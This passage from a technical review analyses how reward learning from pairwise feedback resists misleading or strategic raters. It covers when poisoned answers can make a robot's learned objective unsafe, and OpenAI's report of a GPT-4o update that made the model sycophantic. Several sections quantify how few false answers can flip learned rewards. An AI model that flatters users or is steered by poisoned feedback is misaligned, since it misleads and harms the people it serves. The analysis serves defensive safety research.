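The signed trust values of Hosseini and colleagues are suited to a rater who reverses every answer. Their algorithm learns these values together with the reward. It raises a rater's trust value when her answers agree with the current reward estimate and lowers it when they contradict that estimate.

This works only if the reward starts out pointing in the right direction. The algorithm therefore begins with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all raters, so the first updates follow the larger group. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with starting from a large random reward. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 200 runs with simulated answers.

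| Raters | Start from zero | Start from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried every mixture of ten raters, each of them reliable, random or reversed. Starting from zero, the algorithm found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Results were close to chance when the two groups were the same size, and the algorithm learned the opposite reward when reversed raters were the larger group.

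Hosseini and colleagues prove that the answers determine the reward and the trust values up to a common rescaling, which can include a change of sign. The proof requires chains of shared comparisons that link all the raters. The theorem doesn't cover their experiments, because each rater judged different pairs and the raters are connected only in that their answers all train the same reward model.

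Attackers who mislead only some of the time are harder to correct. When a simulated rater reversed a quarter or half of her answers, her trust value ended near zero or slightly above, so the algorithm gave her answers little weight. A rater who misleads only about vases can keep a high trust value by answering everything else honestly.

The dependence on a majority follows from a symmetry that no algorithm can remove, even with trust values. If the true reward is r and every rater reverses every answer, they will report A as better than B with probability equal to the logistic function of r(B) − r(A). Honest raters whose true reward was −r would produce the same probabilities, so no dataset, however large, can distinguish the two cases.

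Every defence in this section breaks the symmetry with an assumption from outside the data. Mandal and colleagues assume that a small, known fraction of comparisons is corrupted, Ni and Lai assume a limit on reversals, and Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. These assumptions are not interchangeable. If one dishonest rater among ten supplies 60% of the answers, the nine honest raters are a majority but supply only 40% of the answers. Someone who controls six of ten accounts can outnumber the honest raters while supplying few answers. In the vase example, over 97% of all answers are honest, yet 24 false ones are enough to change the result on vases, because 7 honest answers already favoured the broken vase.

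A few answers from a trusted source can replace the majority assumption. If nine trusted answers concern a pair with a reward difference of 2, the majority is wrong only about 0.2% of the time, which is enough to distinguish r from −r. But trusted answers about parcels wouldn't reveal a reversal that affects only vases, because it fits a reward in which only the vase term has changed sign. If an attacker could reverse ten features separately, a developer would need about 90 trusted answers, nine for each feature, and would still get at least one feature wrong about 2% of the time. If answers can set only non-negative weights on fixed objectives, they can't reverse an objective.

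### Raters who want a particular outcome

Strategic raters are hard to detect for a similar reason. In the earlier example, a rater whose true weight on parcels was 0.5 answered as though it were 0.8, because the robot averaged the raters' weights. Her answers were consistent with one another, and an honest rater with a weight of 0.8 would have given the same ones. Trimming her answers or trusting her less would therefore also penalise sincere people with unusual preferences.

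Another approach is to combine the answers so that raters gain nothing by lying. A rule for combining answers is strategyproof if honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others do. When each rater reports a single weight, taking the median is strategyproof, but taking the average is not. A rater who wants a weight below the median can't lower the median by reporting an even lower weight. She can only raise it, by reporting a weight above it, which moves the result further from what she wants.

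This argument requires that the policies can be put in an order where each rater likes a policy less the further it is from her favourite. The order Helper, Balanced, Courier meets this requirement for every weight between 0 and 1. The median also limits sabotage, since one attacker among three raters can't push it outside the range of the two honest reports.

The drawback is that the median does not reflect how much people care. Suppose two raters each put a weight of 0.64 on parcels, and a third puts 0 on parcels and 1 on helping people. The table shows how much each policy is worth to them.

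| Policy | Each rater with weight 0.64 | Rater with weight 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 7.12 | 2 | 16.24 |
| Balanced | 7.00 | 7 | 21.00 |
| Helper | 4.88 | 10 | 19.76 |

The median weight is 0.64, so the robot chooses Courier. The first two raters each gain 0.12 compared with Balanced, and the third loses 5. With the average weight, 0.43, the robot would choose Balanced, which gives the highest total. Averaging honest reports always maximises the total because the aggregate reward is linear in the weights. Making honesty the best choice lowers the total by 4.76, or 23%, in this example.

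The problem is harder with three or more objectives. If three raters each put all their weight on a different objective, the median weight on every objective is zero, which leaves the robot with no objective. More generally, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when raters can rank three or more policies in any order and each policy can win, any strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must let one rater decide the outcome. A rule that treats raters more evenly has to restrict their possible preferences, use chance or leave some incentive to lie.

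When the system learns from pairwise answers, it has to estimate each rater's weight, and errors in the estimate can give raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a rater has a weight of 0.35, just below the point at which Helper and Balanced tie. If sampling error leads the system to estimate her weight at 0.4, and that estimate is the median, the robot chooses Balanced even though she prefers Helper. She can reduce this risk by answering as though her weight were 0. So the median is only approximately strategyproof when there are few answers, and the benefit of exaggerating shrinks as the estimates improve.

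### Guarantees about reward and limits on violations

Mandal and colleagues bound the loss of expected return, Shi and colleagues bound regret, and Bukharin and colleagues bound the average error in the reward. None of these guarantees directly limits how often a policy violates a safety constraint. If the true reward doesn't penalize breaking vases, a policy can achieve the highest possible return and still break them in every run.

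If the true reward penalises violations, a bound on lost return indirectly limits how often a policy can commit them. Suppose the best policy is safe and each violation lowers the return by 20. A policy whose expected return is within 0.5 of the best could commit a violation in up to 2.5% of runs if it gained nothing from doing so. If each violation also let the robot deliver extra parcels worth 15, the net loss would be 5, and the same bound would allow violations in up to 10% of runs.

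CVaR gives a stricter limit. In the case with no extra parcels, limiting the average loss over the worst fifth of runs to 0.5 allows violations in only 0.5% of runs. But the guarantee from Ni and Lai applies to the total over all training episodes, so the average can be low even if early episodes were much worse. Their method also plans optimistically. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable plausible reward, so it may try a dangerous action because it has little information about that action.

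## When no choice of weights can make the combined objective unsafe

A system that learns only weights can sometimes have a stronger guarantee than a bound on lost return. If every non-negative weight vector leads to a safe policy, false answers can still give the delivery robot the wrong balance between parcels and people, but they cannot make it unsafe, however many there are. Whether every such vector leads to a safe policy depends on the marginal objectives, and the requirement on them is stricter than it first appears.

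### MORAL's test with misleading answers

Peschl and colleagues tested the idea in the Delivery grid, using only the two objectives learned from the experts who avoided vases while helping people or cleaning tiles. A simulated rater then answered 25 questions, always choosing the run that broke more vases. Over three training runs, the number of broken vases still fell.

The rater failed because her answers could change only the weights, and both learned rewards penalised breaking vases. In *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, a master's thesis on the same system, Peschl (2021) trained the two experts with a reward of 1 for each person helped or tile cleaned and a penalty of 1 for each broken vase. Their demonstrations therefore reflected an aversion to breaking vases. Misleading answers could at most shift weight towards whichever learned reward penalised breakage less.

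Three runs are weak evidence, since a method that failed half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. The rater was also not the most dangerous one possible. Once the policy rarely breaks vases, most pairs of runs contain no broken vase, so her rule doesn't favour either run. At an average of 0.2 broken vases per run, about two thirds of pairs would contain none if breakages were independent. A cleverer attacker would look for the weight vector that leads to the most breakage and answer as though those weights reflected her own preferences.

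A separate experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing that. Peschl ran MORAL with honest answers for ten intended ratios between the two tasks, from about 1:6 to 6:1, and the number of broken vases stayed close to zero at every ratio. This suggests that no weights in that range would have given the attacker what she wanted.

The result changed when the hand-written delivery reward became a third objective. That reward ignores vases, and as its weight increased, more vases were broken. In Peschl's charts, the averages range from about 0.1 to 0.8 broken vases per run, on a grid with eight vases.

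Suppose that breaking a vase saves enough time to deliver 0.25 more parcels on average, and that each learned reward subtracts 1 per broken vase. With a weight of w on parcels and 1 − w on the learned rewards together, breaking a vase gains 0.25w and loses 1 − w, so the robot breaks vases when w is above 0.8. Peschl notes that putting more weight on the learned rewards keeps breakage fairly low, but we can't rely on misleading answers to produce such weights.

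Peschl and colleagues therefore make the guarantee only when all marginal rewards "induce safe behavior". The delivery reward clearly fails this condition, because a robot trained on it alone has no reason to go around a vase. But the phrase could be read as requiring only that the best policy for each objective is safe, which isn't enough for the guarantee to hold.

### Safe objectives can combine into an unsafe one

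The example and proof below are original derivations, not published results, and the numbers are invented. Suppose parcels arrive at one end of a building, people need help at the other end, and the room in between is so full of vases that nobody can cross it without breaking one. The robot can stay at the parcel end (policy A), stay at the other end (policy B), or go back and forth (policy U, for unsafe).

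| Policy | Parcels | People helped | Aggregate at w = (0.8, 0.2) | At w = (0.5, 0.5) | At w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B (safe) | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| U (unsafe) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A is best if only parcels count, and B is best if only helping counts. Both are safe, so a designer who trained a robot on each objective separately would see no broken vases. But with a weight of w on parcels, A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w) and U is always worth 6. U is therefore best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it ties with a safe policy at either end of that range.

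The two single-objective robots avoid the vases only because they have no need to cross the room. Neither reward penalises crossing it. Demonstrations of A and B would contain no broken vases, and neither would good demonstrations from MORAL's experts. Demonstrations alone therefore don't show whether a robot will still avoid the vases once it has something to gain from crossing.

With three or more objectives, testing them in pairs can miss unsafe combinations. For example, suppose three safe policies have returns of (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), an unsafe policy has returns of (4, 4, 4), and the weights sum to 1. If only two objectives have weight, the better of the two matching safe policies is worth at least 5, while the unsafe policy is worth 4. With equal weights on all three, each safe policy is worth only 3.3, so the unsafe policy has the highest value.

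Peschl proves a theorem that seems to rule out such cases. MORAL's training objective includes a bonus for random behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, the best policy then follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to e raised to its aggregate reward. This makes the combined policy a weighted geometric mean of the distributions that the system inferred for the experts:

P(trajectory) = P₁(trajectory)^w₁ × P₂(trajectory)^w₂ / Z

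Here P₁ and P₂ are the two experts' distributions, the weights add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. According to the theorem, if both experts give a low enough probability to every trajectory in some undesirable set, the combined policy will rarely follow any of those trajectories.

The proof limits the numerator, but Z can also shrink when the experts' distributions overlap little. If A, B and U are the only possible trajectories, the parcel expert and the other expert each give U a probability of 1.8%, yet the combined policy follows U 58% of the time at equal weights. Tripling all the rewards lowers each expert's probability for U to 0.0006% but raises the combined policy's to 91%. So no single upper limit on the experts' probabilities for U keeps the combined policy safe for every pair of experts. Peschl describes the theorem as an approximate justification, not a formal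 criterion for all environments.

The limit becomes a usable guarantee if the experts share some safe behaviour. Suppose both distributions give the same safe trajectory a probability of at least q. Then Z is at least q, and n unsafe trajectories that each have a probability of at most δ under both experts have a combined probability of at most nδ/q. In the example, the parcel expert almost never does what the helping expert does, so q is tiny and the limit is useless.

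### The exact condition

The A, B and U example is unsafe because no safe compromise does as well as U. Let a random mixture be a policy that picks one of several safe policies at the start of each run, with fixed probabilities. The exact condition is then:

Every non-negative weight vector has a safe policy that strictly beats U if and only if a single random mixture of safe policies strictly beats U on every objective.

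Only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, so we can assume they add up to 1. This leaves out the case where every weight is zero and all policies tie. We also assume a finite list of safe policies.

If a mixture beats U on every objective, its aggregate reward is higher than U's whatever the weights. That reward is an average over the mixture's members, so at least one member does at least as well as the mixture and therefore beats U.

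The other direction uses the minimax theorem from game theory. Imagine a game in which one player picks a safe policy s, the other picks an objective i, and the payoff is the lead of s over U on that objective, R_i(s) − R_i(U), where R_i is the return on objective i. A random choice of policy is a mixture λ, and a random choice of objective is a weight vector w. The theorem states that it makes no difference which player commits first:

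max over λ of min over i of Σ_s λ_s (R_i(s) − R_i(U)) = min over w of max over s of Σ_i w_i (R_i(s) − R_i(U))

The right-hand side is the best safe policy's lead over U at the weights where that lead is smallest. If, at every weight vector, some safe policy beats U, this lead is positive. The left-hand side equals it, so some mixture beats U on every objective. We call the common value the margin, because the best safe policy leads U by at least that much at any weights.

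In the example, the best mixture follows A in half of all runs and B in the other half. Its returns are (5, 5), 1 less than U's on each objective, so the margin is −1. A penalty of more than 1 on U in both objectives therefore makes every weight vector safe. With a penalty of 1.5, U's returns fall to (4.5, 4.5) and the margin rises to 0.5. The penalties can differ as long as they add up to more than 2. One could even be zero if the other were more than 2, because U helps fewer people than B and delivers fewer parcels than A. A zero penalty wouldn't work for the delivery reward in MORAL, because breaking vases lets the robot deliver more packages than any safe policy could.

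A designer might instead require every safe policy to score higher than U on each objective separately, which is sufficient but much stricter. Policy B delivers no parcels, so the penalty would have to exceed 6 to bring U's parcel return below zero. An unnecessarily large penalty can also keep the robot from doing useful work wherever there is a slight chance of breaking something.

If there are several unsafe policies, each must pass the test, but the mixture that beats it can be different for each one. At any particular weights, the robot can follow the best single safe policy. The mixtures are only used to prove that such a policy exists, so the robot never has to follow them.

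For a short list of policies, linear programming finds the best mixture and its margin directly, which is more reliable than trying a range of weights. If U had returns of (5.1, 5.1), it would be best only for w between 0.49 and 0.51, and a sweep in steps of 0.05 could miss it. But a realistic system has far too many policies to list, so the condition is hard to check.

Designers also usually assign rewards to states, not to whole policies, and putting the states in the right order doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, studied a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. They randomly sampled 1,000 reward functions in which lava scored lowest, ordinary squares higher and the goal highest. They compared policies by how soon and how often each one reached the goal, and how soon and how often it ended in lava. For 90.5% of the reward functions,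 another policy was at least as good as the resulting one in all these respects and better in at least one.

One such reward function gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever costs 9 in total, so falling into lava can be the cheaper way to stop. Zhou and colleagues prove that a simple rule prevents dominated policies of this kind when both lava and the goal end the run:

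lava reward < ordinary reward / (1 − discount factor) < goal reward

If every marginal objective obeys this rule with the same lava, goal and discount factor, so does every weighted sum of them whose weights are non-negative and not all zero, because multiplying inequalities by such weights and adding them preserves their direction. No such choice of weights can therefore lead to a dominated policy. However, the resulting policy may still risk the lava to reach the goal sooner, so the rule doesn't replace a safety constraint. It also doesn't cover objectives with different goals, such as parcels and helping.

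### When the other premises fail

Even if the marginal objectives meet the exact condition, the guarantee depends on how the system combines them, how accurately it learned them and how well it trains.

Negative weights break the guarantee because they turn penalties into rewards. If one marginal objective gives −1 for each broken vase, a negative weight on that objective rewards a robot for breaking them. In the repaired example, where U has returns of (4.5, 4.5), weights of (−0.5, −0.5) make U worth −4.5 and both safe policies worth −5, so U scores highest. MORAL rules this out because its prior gives negative weights a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If the prior were instead a bell curve centred on zero, a rater who reversed all her answers could push the weights below zero.

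The aggregate reward must also be a weighted sum. Suppose a designer wants balanced behaviour and scores each run by the lower of its two counts. Every run of A or B then scores 0, while a run of U scores 4.5 even after the penalty. Mixing A and B doesn't help because each run follows only one of them. If the designer instead applied the formula to average returns over many runs, the half-and-half mixture would score 5 and beat U.

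*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) studies game-playing agents that receive a penalty of 10 for each step that violates an ethical rule. It points out that scoring single runs and scoring averages can lead to different choices only when the formula isn't linear. A weighted sum is linear, so it avoids this discrepancy, but its linearity also prevents the robot from ever selecting compromises such as Mostly courier.

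The robot trains on the learned rewards, so the condition must hold for them despite any errors they contain. If each learned return is within e of its true value, the learned margin is at most 2e smaller than the true one. In the repaired example, the true margin is 0.5, so the learned margin stays positive if every error is below 0.25. A larger penalty would allow larger errors, provided that the learned reward penalises the unsafe event at all.

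A learned reward may wrongly score an event that never appeared in its training data. Peschl notes that experts can't be expected to demonstrate forbidden acts. In Delivery, the reward networks still had some data on broken vases, because their training also used runs of policies that broke vases early on. But if neither the experts nor the training policies ever spill water on a power socket, for example, the learned rewards could give that outcome almost any score. All the marginal objectives can share this flaw, and then no choice of weights corrects it.

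Training tends to exploit such errors, and Peschl and colleagues got worse results when they trained a policy on learned rewards again. Inspecting a reward function beforehand is difficult because, as Peschl observes, people have to train a policy on it to see what it leads to, whereas they can look through a set of demonstrations directly.

Finally, the robot must come close to the best policy, and how close depends on the margin. As with the earlier bounds on lost return, the share of unsafe runs can be as high as the shortfall in aggregate reward divided by the margin. With a margin of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.1, up to 20% of runs can be unsafe. Policies that do harm only occasionally are the hardest to exclude. For example, a policy that copies A but breaks one vase in every 1,000 runs has almost the same returns as A, so its margin is tiny unless the penalty per vase is very large.

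MORAL's bonus for random behaviour makes such a shortfall likely. In the repaired example with equal weights, a bonus of the size assumed in the geometric-mean formula would make the robot follow U in 23% of runs, even though both safe policies have higher aggregate rewards. Reducing this to 1% requires a penalty of about 4.9 on U in each objective, whereas a penalty of just over 1 is enough if the robot always takes the best option.

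The size of the weights also matters here. Halving both weights doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes rewards count for less relative to the bonus, which raises the share of unsafe runs from 23% to 28%. The guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, so a robot may still break vases while it learns.

### Results that prove only that some weight is safe

Several theorems make a weaker claim, that a large enough weight on an ethical objective makes the best policy ethical. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) consider an agent with an ordinary task and a separate ethical reward. The ethical reward subtracts one point when an action breaks a norm and adds at most one point when an action is praiseworthy. A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much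 of the praise reward as possible.

The theorem requires a finite environment in which at least one ethical policy exists. It then guarantees a finite weight at which every optimal policy is ethical and does the ordinary task as well as any ethical policy can. The proof compares the best ethical policy with an unethical one that does better at the task. As the ethical weight grows, the ethical policy's lead in total reward changes along a straight line from negative to positive and crosses zero once. The crossing point is:

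(task return lost by acting ethically) / (ethical return gained by acting ethically)

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a largest crossing point. At any weight above it, the ethical policy scores higher than all the others.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work through a small case in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to its destination. The agent can throw the rubbish aside without regard for a passer-by, throw it only when this won't hit anyone, or carry it to a bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

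| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw without care | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hit anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

They set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The agent learned to use the bin, as the theorem predicts for one that finds an optimal policy.

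The table also shows that this result falls far short of safety at all weights. Here the task has a fixed weight of 1. If the two weights instead have to add up to 1, the agent stops throwing rubbish carelessly only when the ethical objective has more than 84% of the weight. Misleading answers that lowered its share to 80% would make the agent hit people again. The theorem rules this out only if the designer sets the weight and doesn't let the answers change it.

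The assumption of a finite environment also matters. Suppose a car can exceed the speed limit by any amount x, with a reward of √x for the time saved and an ethical penalty of wx, where w is the weight. The best choice is then x = 1/(4w²). A higher weight brings the car closer to the limit, but no finite weight makes it obey the limit exactly, because the reward exceeds the penalty whenever the violation is small enough.

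*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives a second result of this kind. During training, a theorem prover checks each action against a set of norms, and the agent receives a punishment if the prover proves that the action is forbidden. If a compliant policy exists, some weight on the punishments makes every optimal policy compliant. The test case was a version of Pac-Man with a norm of benevolence that forbids eating ghosts, even though eating them earns points.

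Neufeld reports that the method works regardless of the size of the punishment, but if each punishment is half as large, the weight has to be twice as large to have the same effect. The other method in the paper puts compliance first and considers the game score only among actions that do equally well on compliance. In Pac-Man, it found the same policy as the weighted sum. Because the order is strict, there is no weight between safety and the task that wrong answers could lower, although the system still has to learn correctly which actions comply.

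*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the ethical-weight approach to several moral values, using linear programming. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has to balance safety, comfort and reaching its destination, and its behaviour changes with how these values are ranked. The result again concerns a suitable choice of weights for a given ranking. If pairwise answers determined the ranking, misleading answers could put comfort before safety.

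### An added signal that weakened a protective one

A developer can also reduce the influence of a protective objective when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

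Training combined several reward signals, and OpenAI states that these signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which score single responses instead of comparing pairs. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

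An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an agreeable response scores 0.2 less than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 more on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the agreeable response has the higher combined score once w exceeds about 0.29. As with the delivery reward, no mixture of frank responses could beat the agreeable one on every signal, so the exact condition fails.

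We can't tell from the evidence how much of the problem came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report any comparison in which it removed one change at a time. It does report that each change had looked beneficial individually, which is also what a designer would see in the A, B and U example. User ratings alone might have favoured sycophancy, or the problem might have appeared only when the changes were combined.

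In OpenAI's tests before the release, the combined model's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results.

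## Safety preferences that all raters share

A system that learns only weights depends on its marginal objectives for safety. If answers determine the whole reward, safety has to come from the raters, who may want very different things. But raters who disagree about parcels and helping can still agree that the robot shouldn't break vases. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies whether a system can learn such a shared preference from mixed answers and apply it to a new task whose reward ignores safety.

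### A penalty large enough for everyone to agree

In the model, each rater's reward for an action is the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part is −K if the action is unsafe in that state and 0 otherwise. The system is given only the raters' answers, not the two parts or what each rater wants.

Let M be the largest size of any personal reward, positive or negative, and L the number of steps in a trajectory. A safe trajectory, which contains no unsafe action, is worth at least −LM to any rater. An unsafe one is worth at most LM − K. Every rater therefore prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one if −LM is greater than LM − K, which means:

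K > 2LM

With 10 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty K must exceed 20 to ensure that every rater prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. At K = 25, the worst possible safe run is worth −10 and the best possible unsafe run is worth −15. At K = 15, the unsafe run would be worth −5, so a rater with those personal rewards would choose it over the safe run.

Under Lin and Brown's first theorem, a single reward learned from everyone's answers also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, given unlimited data. This part of the theorem relies on a result about voting.

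### How one reward ranks options for many raters

The Borda count of an option is the probability that a rater prefers it to an option drawn at random, where a comparison with itself counts as one half. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda counts, even when the raters have different rewards. Fitting adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. All options face the same opponents, so an option with more wins gets a higher reward.

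The proof requires a finite set of options, uniformly random pairs, unlimited answers and a reward function that can give each option any value. A robot's learned reward is usually a sum over steps, which may not be able to reproduce the Borda order.

If every rater prefers one run to another, the preferred run has the higher Borda count, which proves the theorem. Flipping answers at a constant rate below one half preserves the order of the Borda counts, just as it does for a single pair.

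The table shows an invented example with 10 steps, K = 25 and two groups of raters.

| Run | Value to parcel raters | Value to helping raters | Borda count, equal groups | Borda count, 80% parcel raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, mostly parcels | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Safe, mostly helping | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Unsafe, only parcels | −15 | −25 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Unsafe, only helping | −25 | −15 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

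The safe runs come first in both cases. But when parcel raters give 80% of the answers, the learned order matches theirs exactly, and the other group affects only the size of the gaps.

### When one group decides the order

Lin and Brown's second theorem gives a share of the data above which this must happen. With T trajectories, the learned order is entirely one group's if its share exceeds

(T − 1) / (N + T)

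N is the smallest number of trajectories that this group ranks between any two trajectories whose order the groups disagree on. It is zero whenever another group reverses any of this group's preferences, because at least one reversed pair must be adjacent in this group's ranking. The threshold is then 1 − 1/T, which is 75% in the table and 99.9% with 1,000 trajectories.

The theorem guarantees a takeover above this share but doesn't rule one out below it. In the table, any share above 50% is enough, which matches a tighter bound in the paper's appendix. A group can also decide which run comes first without controlling the whole order. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. These users prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the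 grants less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters rank the delivery robot's runs as Courier, Balanced, Helper, and the other 40% rank them as Balanced, Courier, Helper. If everyone answers honestly, Courier has the highest Borda count, 0.70 compared with 0.63 for Balanced. If the 40% pretend to like Courier least, Courier's count falls to 0.57 and Balanced wins.

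Raters who lie about safety can also give an unsafe run the highest Borda count without being a majority. Suppose half of a large set of runs are unsafe and all honest raters share one ranking. The best unsafe run has a Borda count of about 0.5 among honest raters, because it beats only the other unsafe runs. If the liars rank that run first and put the safe runs last in reverse order, it gets the highest count overall once the liars supply more than a third of the answers. If nine tenths of the runs are unsafe, about 9% of the answers is enough.

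### Why adding the learned reward to a new task can fail

Now suppose the robot gets a new task that rewards only helping. The obvious approach is to train on (1 − ω) times the task reward plus ω times the learned reward. In the example above, let the task rewards of the four runs be 2, 8, 0 and 10, in the order of the table, and the learned rewards 3, 1, −2 and −4. The robot should choose the safe helping run, whose task reward is 8, but it does so only if ω is between 0.29 and 0.75. Below this range it chooses the unsafe helping run, and above it the safe parcel run, because the learned reward still includes the majority's preference for parcels.

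The right range also depends on the scale of the learned reward. If the learned rewards are ten times as large, the range becomes 0.04 to 0.23, so a weight of 0.5 no longer works. The theorems fix only the order of the rewards, and pairwise answers give poor estimates of large gaps, as shown earlier. The new task has no safety signal, so a developer can't easily tell which weight ω is right.

### Combining behaviours instead of rewards

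Lin and Brown propose combining the behaviours that raters like. Their system takes a set of 16 answers from one rater and uses four numbers to summarise what she seems to want. The answers must be grouped by rater, but the rater can stay anonymous. The system then learns a policy for each summary. For a new task, these low-level policies stay fixed while a high-level policy learns which one to follow at each step, using only that task's reward. If every low-level policy avoids unsafe actions, the robot should avoid them too, whatever the new task rewards.

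One version, Safe-VPL, learns a reward for each summary and trains the policies on it. The other, Safe-CPL, learns the policies directly from the answers. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, also learn separate rewards or policies for hidden groups, but their theorem assumes answers without noise.

Lin and Brown tested both versions in six simulated environments. In three, a ball had to reach a target, run, or move in circles without entering forbidden areas, and in the other three, simulated animals had to obey a speed limit. Programs with two or four different goals served as the raters. The table shows averages over the six environments, with three training runs each. A task reward of 1 equals that of a system that knows the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 equals that of a system that ignores safety.

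| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus reward from safety-only answers | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Adding rewards works well when the answers concern only safety, which suggests that the personal goals in the learned reward cause much of the trouble. The two proposed methods are safer on average, but their advantage is not consistent. Nearly all of Safe-VPL's cost comes from the target-reaching task, where it was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for adding rewards at equal weight.

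In another test, one kind of rater supplied ten times as many answers as each of the others. Safe-VPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03 and Safe-CPL's from 0.02 to 0.04, with little change in task reward. Reward combination's cost, averaged over ten values of ω, rose from 0.35 to 0.45, and its task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93. These averages include poor choices of ω, so a well-tuned ω would do better.

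When the systems could also practise the new task, the imbalance cut reward combination's task reward from 1.15 to 0.83 but barely changed its cost, from 0.34 to 0.32. This fits the two theorems, since the majority's goals distort the learned reward while the agreement on safety remains.

Random flips had the opposite effect on the proposed methods. As Lin and Brown reversed more labels, safety got worse while task reward stayed about the same. They show this in graphs without giving figures. Flipping labels at a constant rate preserves the Borda order when data are unlimited, so the drop in safety must have another cause, such as limited data, wrong summaries of what raters want or penalties that the flips have shrunk. The tests don't separate these causes.

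The first theorem also does not cover the experiments. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because larger penalties hindered exploration, and the raters compared clips of 16 or 64 steps. In the target-reaching task, each step at the target earns 1, so the theorem requires K to exceed 32. A clip with 12 steps at the target and one in a hazardous area scores 12 − 10 = 2, which is higher than the score of a safe clip that never reaches the target.

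The main tests also used plenty of data, with 80,000 answers from each kind of rater, and all the raters judged the same pairs. When they judged different pairs, as real raters often would, Safe-CPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.10. No people took part, so it is unknown whether real raters' answers agree on safety clearly enough for that agreement to be learned.

A small language test shows why switching between behaviours helps. The system chose between pairs of responses about pets, some of which were harmful. One simulated user, who supplied 80% of the answers, ranked the topics A, B, C, and the other ranked them C, B, A. A new task with the ranking B, A, C matches neither user, but the system can follow the second user when comparing A with B and the first user otherwise. Over two such tasks, it never chose a harmful response and had an average reward of 0.75. Training on the task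 reward alone raised the average to 0.95, but the system then chose harmful responses 24% of the time. If harmful content is equally likely in either response, a perfectly safe system could get at most 0.75, because the higher-ranked response is harmful in a quarter of the pairs.

### When switching between safe policies is safe

Corollary A.6 in Lin and Brown's appendix states that any combination of the low-level policies is safe if each is optimal for its own learned reward. The proof also requires each policy to be optimal in every state where the robot might switch to it, including states the policy would never reach by itself. Suppose the helping policy steers the robot carefully between some vases, where the parcel policy never goes. The parcel policy can be optimal from its usual starting point and still break a vase if it takes over halfway through. Outcomes must also be certain,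 because the correct order of trajectories doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

Theorem A.7 allows for imperfect policies. If each policy falls short of the best value by at most δ and a run uses at most m policies, the theorem bounds the expected number of violations by mδ/K, where K is the penalty for each violation. The proof assumes that each violation lowers a policy's value by at least K, which is false if breaking the rule also brings a personal gain. For example, suppose a run has 10 steps, the personal reward at each step is between −1 and 1, and K = 30. Suppose also that the best safe run is worth −10 and a run with one violation is worth 10 − 30 = −20. A policy that takes the unsafe run 10% of the time falls short by 1 and commits an average of 0.1 violations per run, three times the theorem's limit of 1/30. For a single policy with deterministic outcomes, dividing by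 K − 2LM instead of K corrects the bound, where L is the number of steps and M is the largest size of the personal reward at each step.

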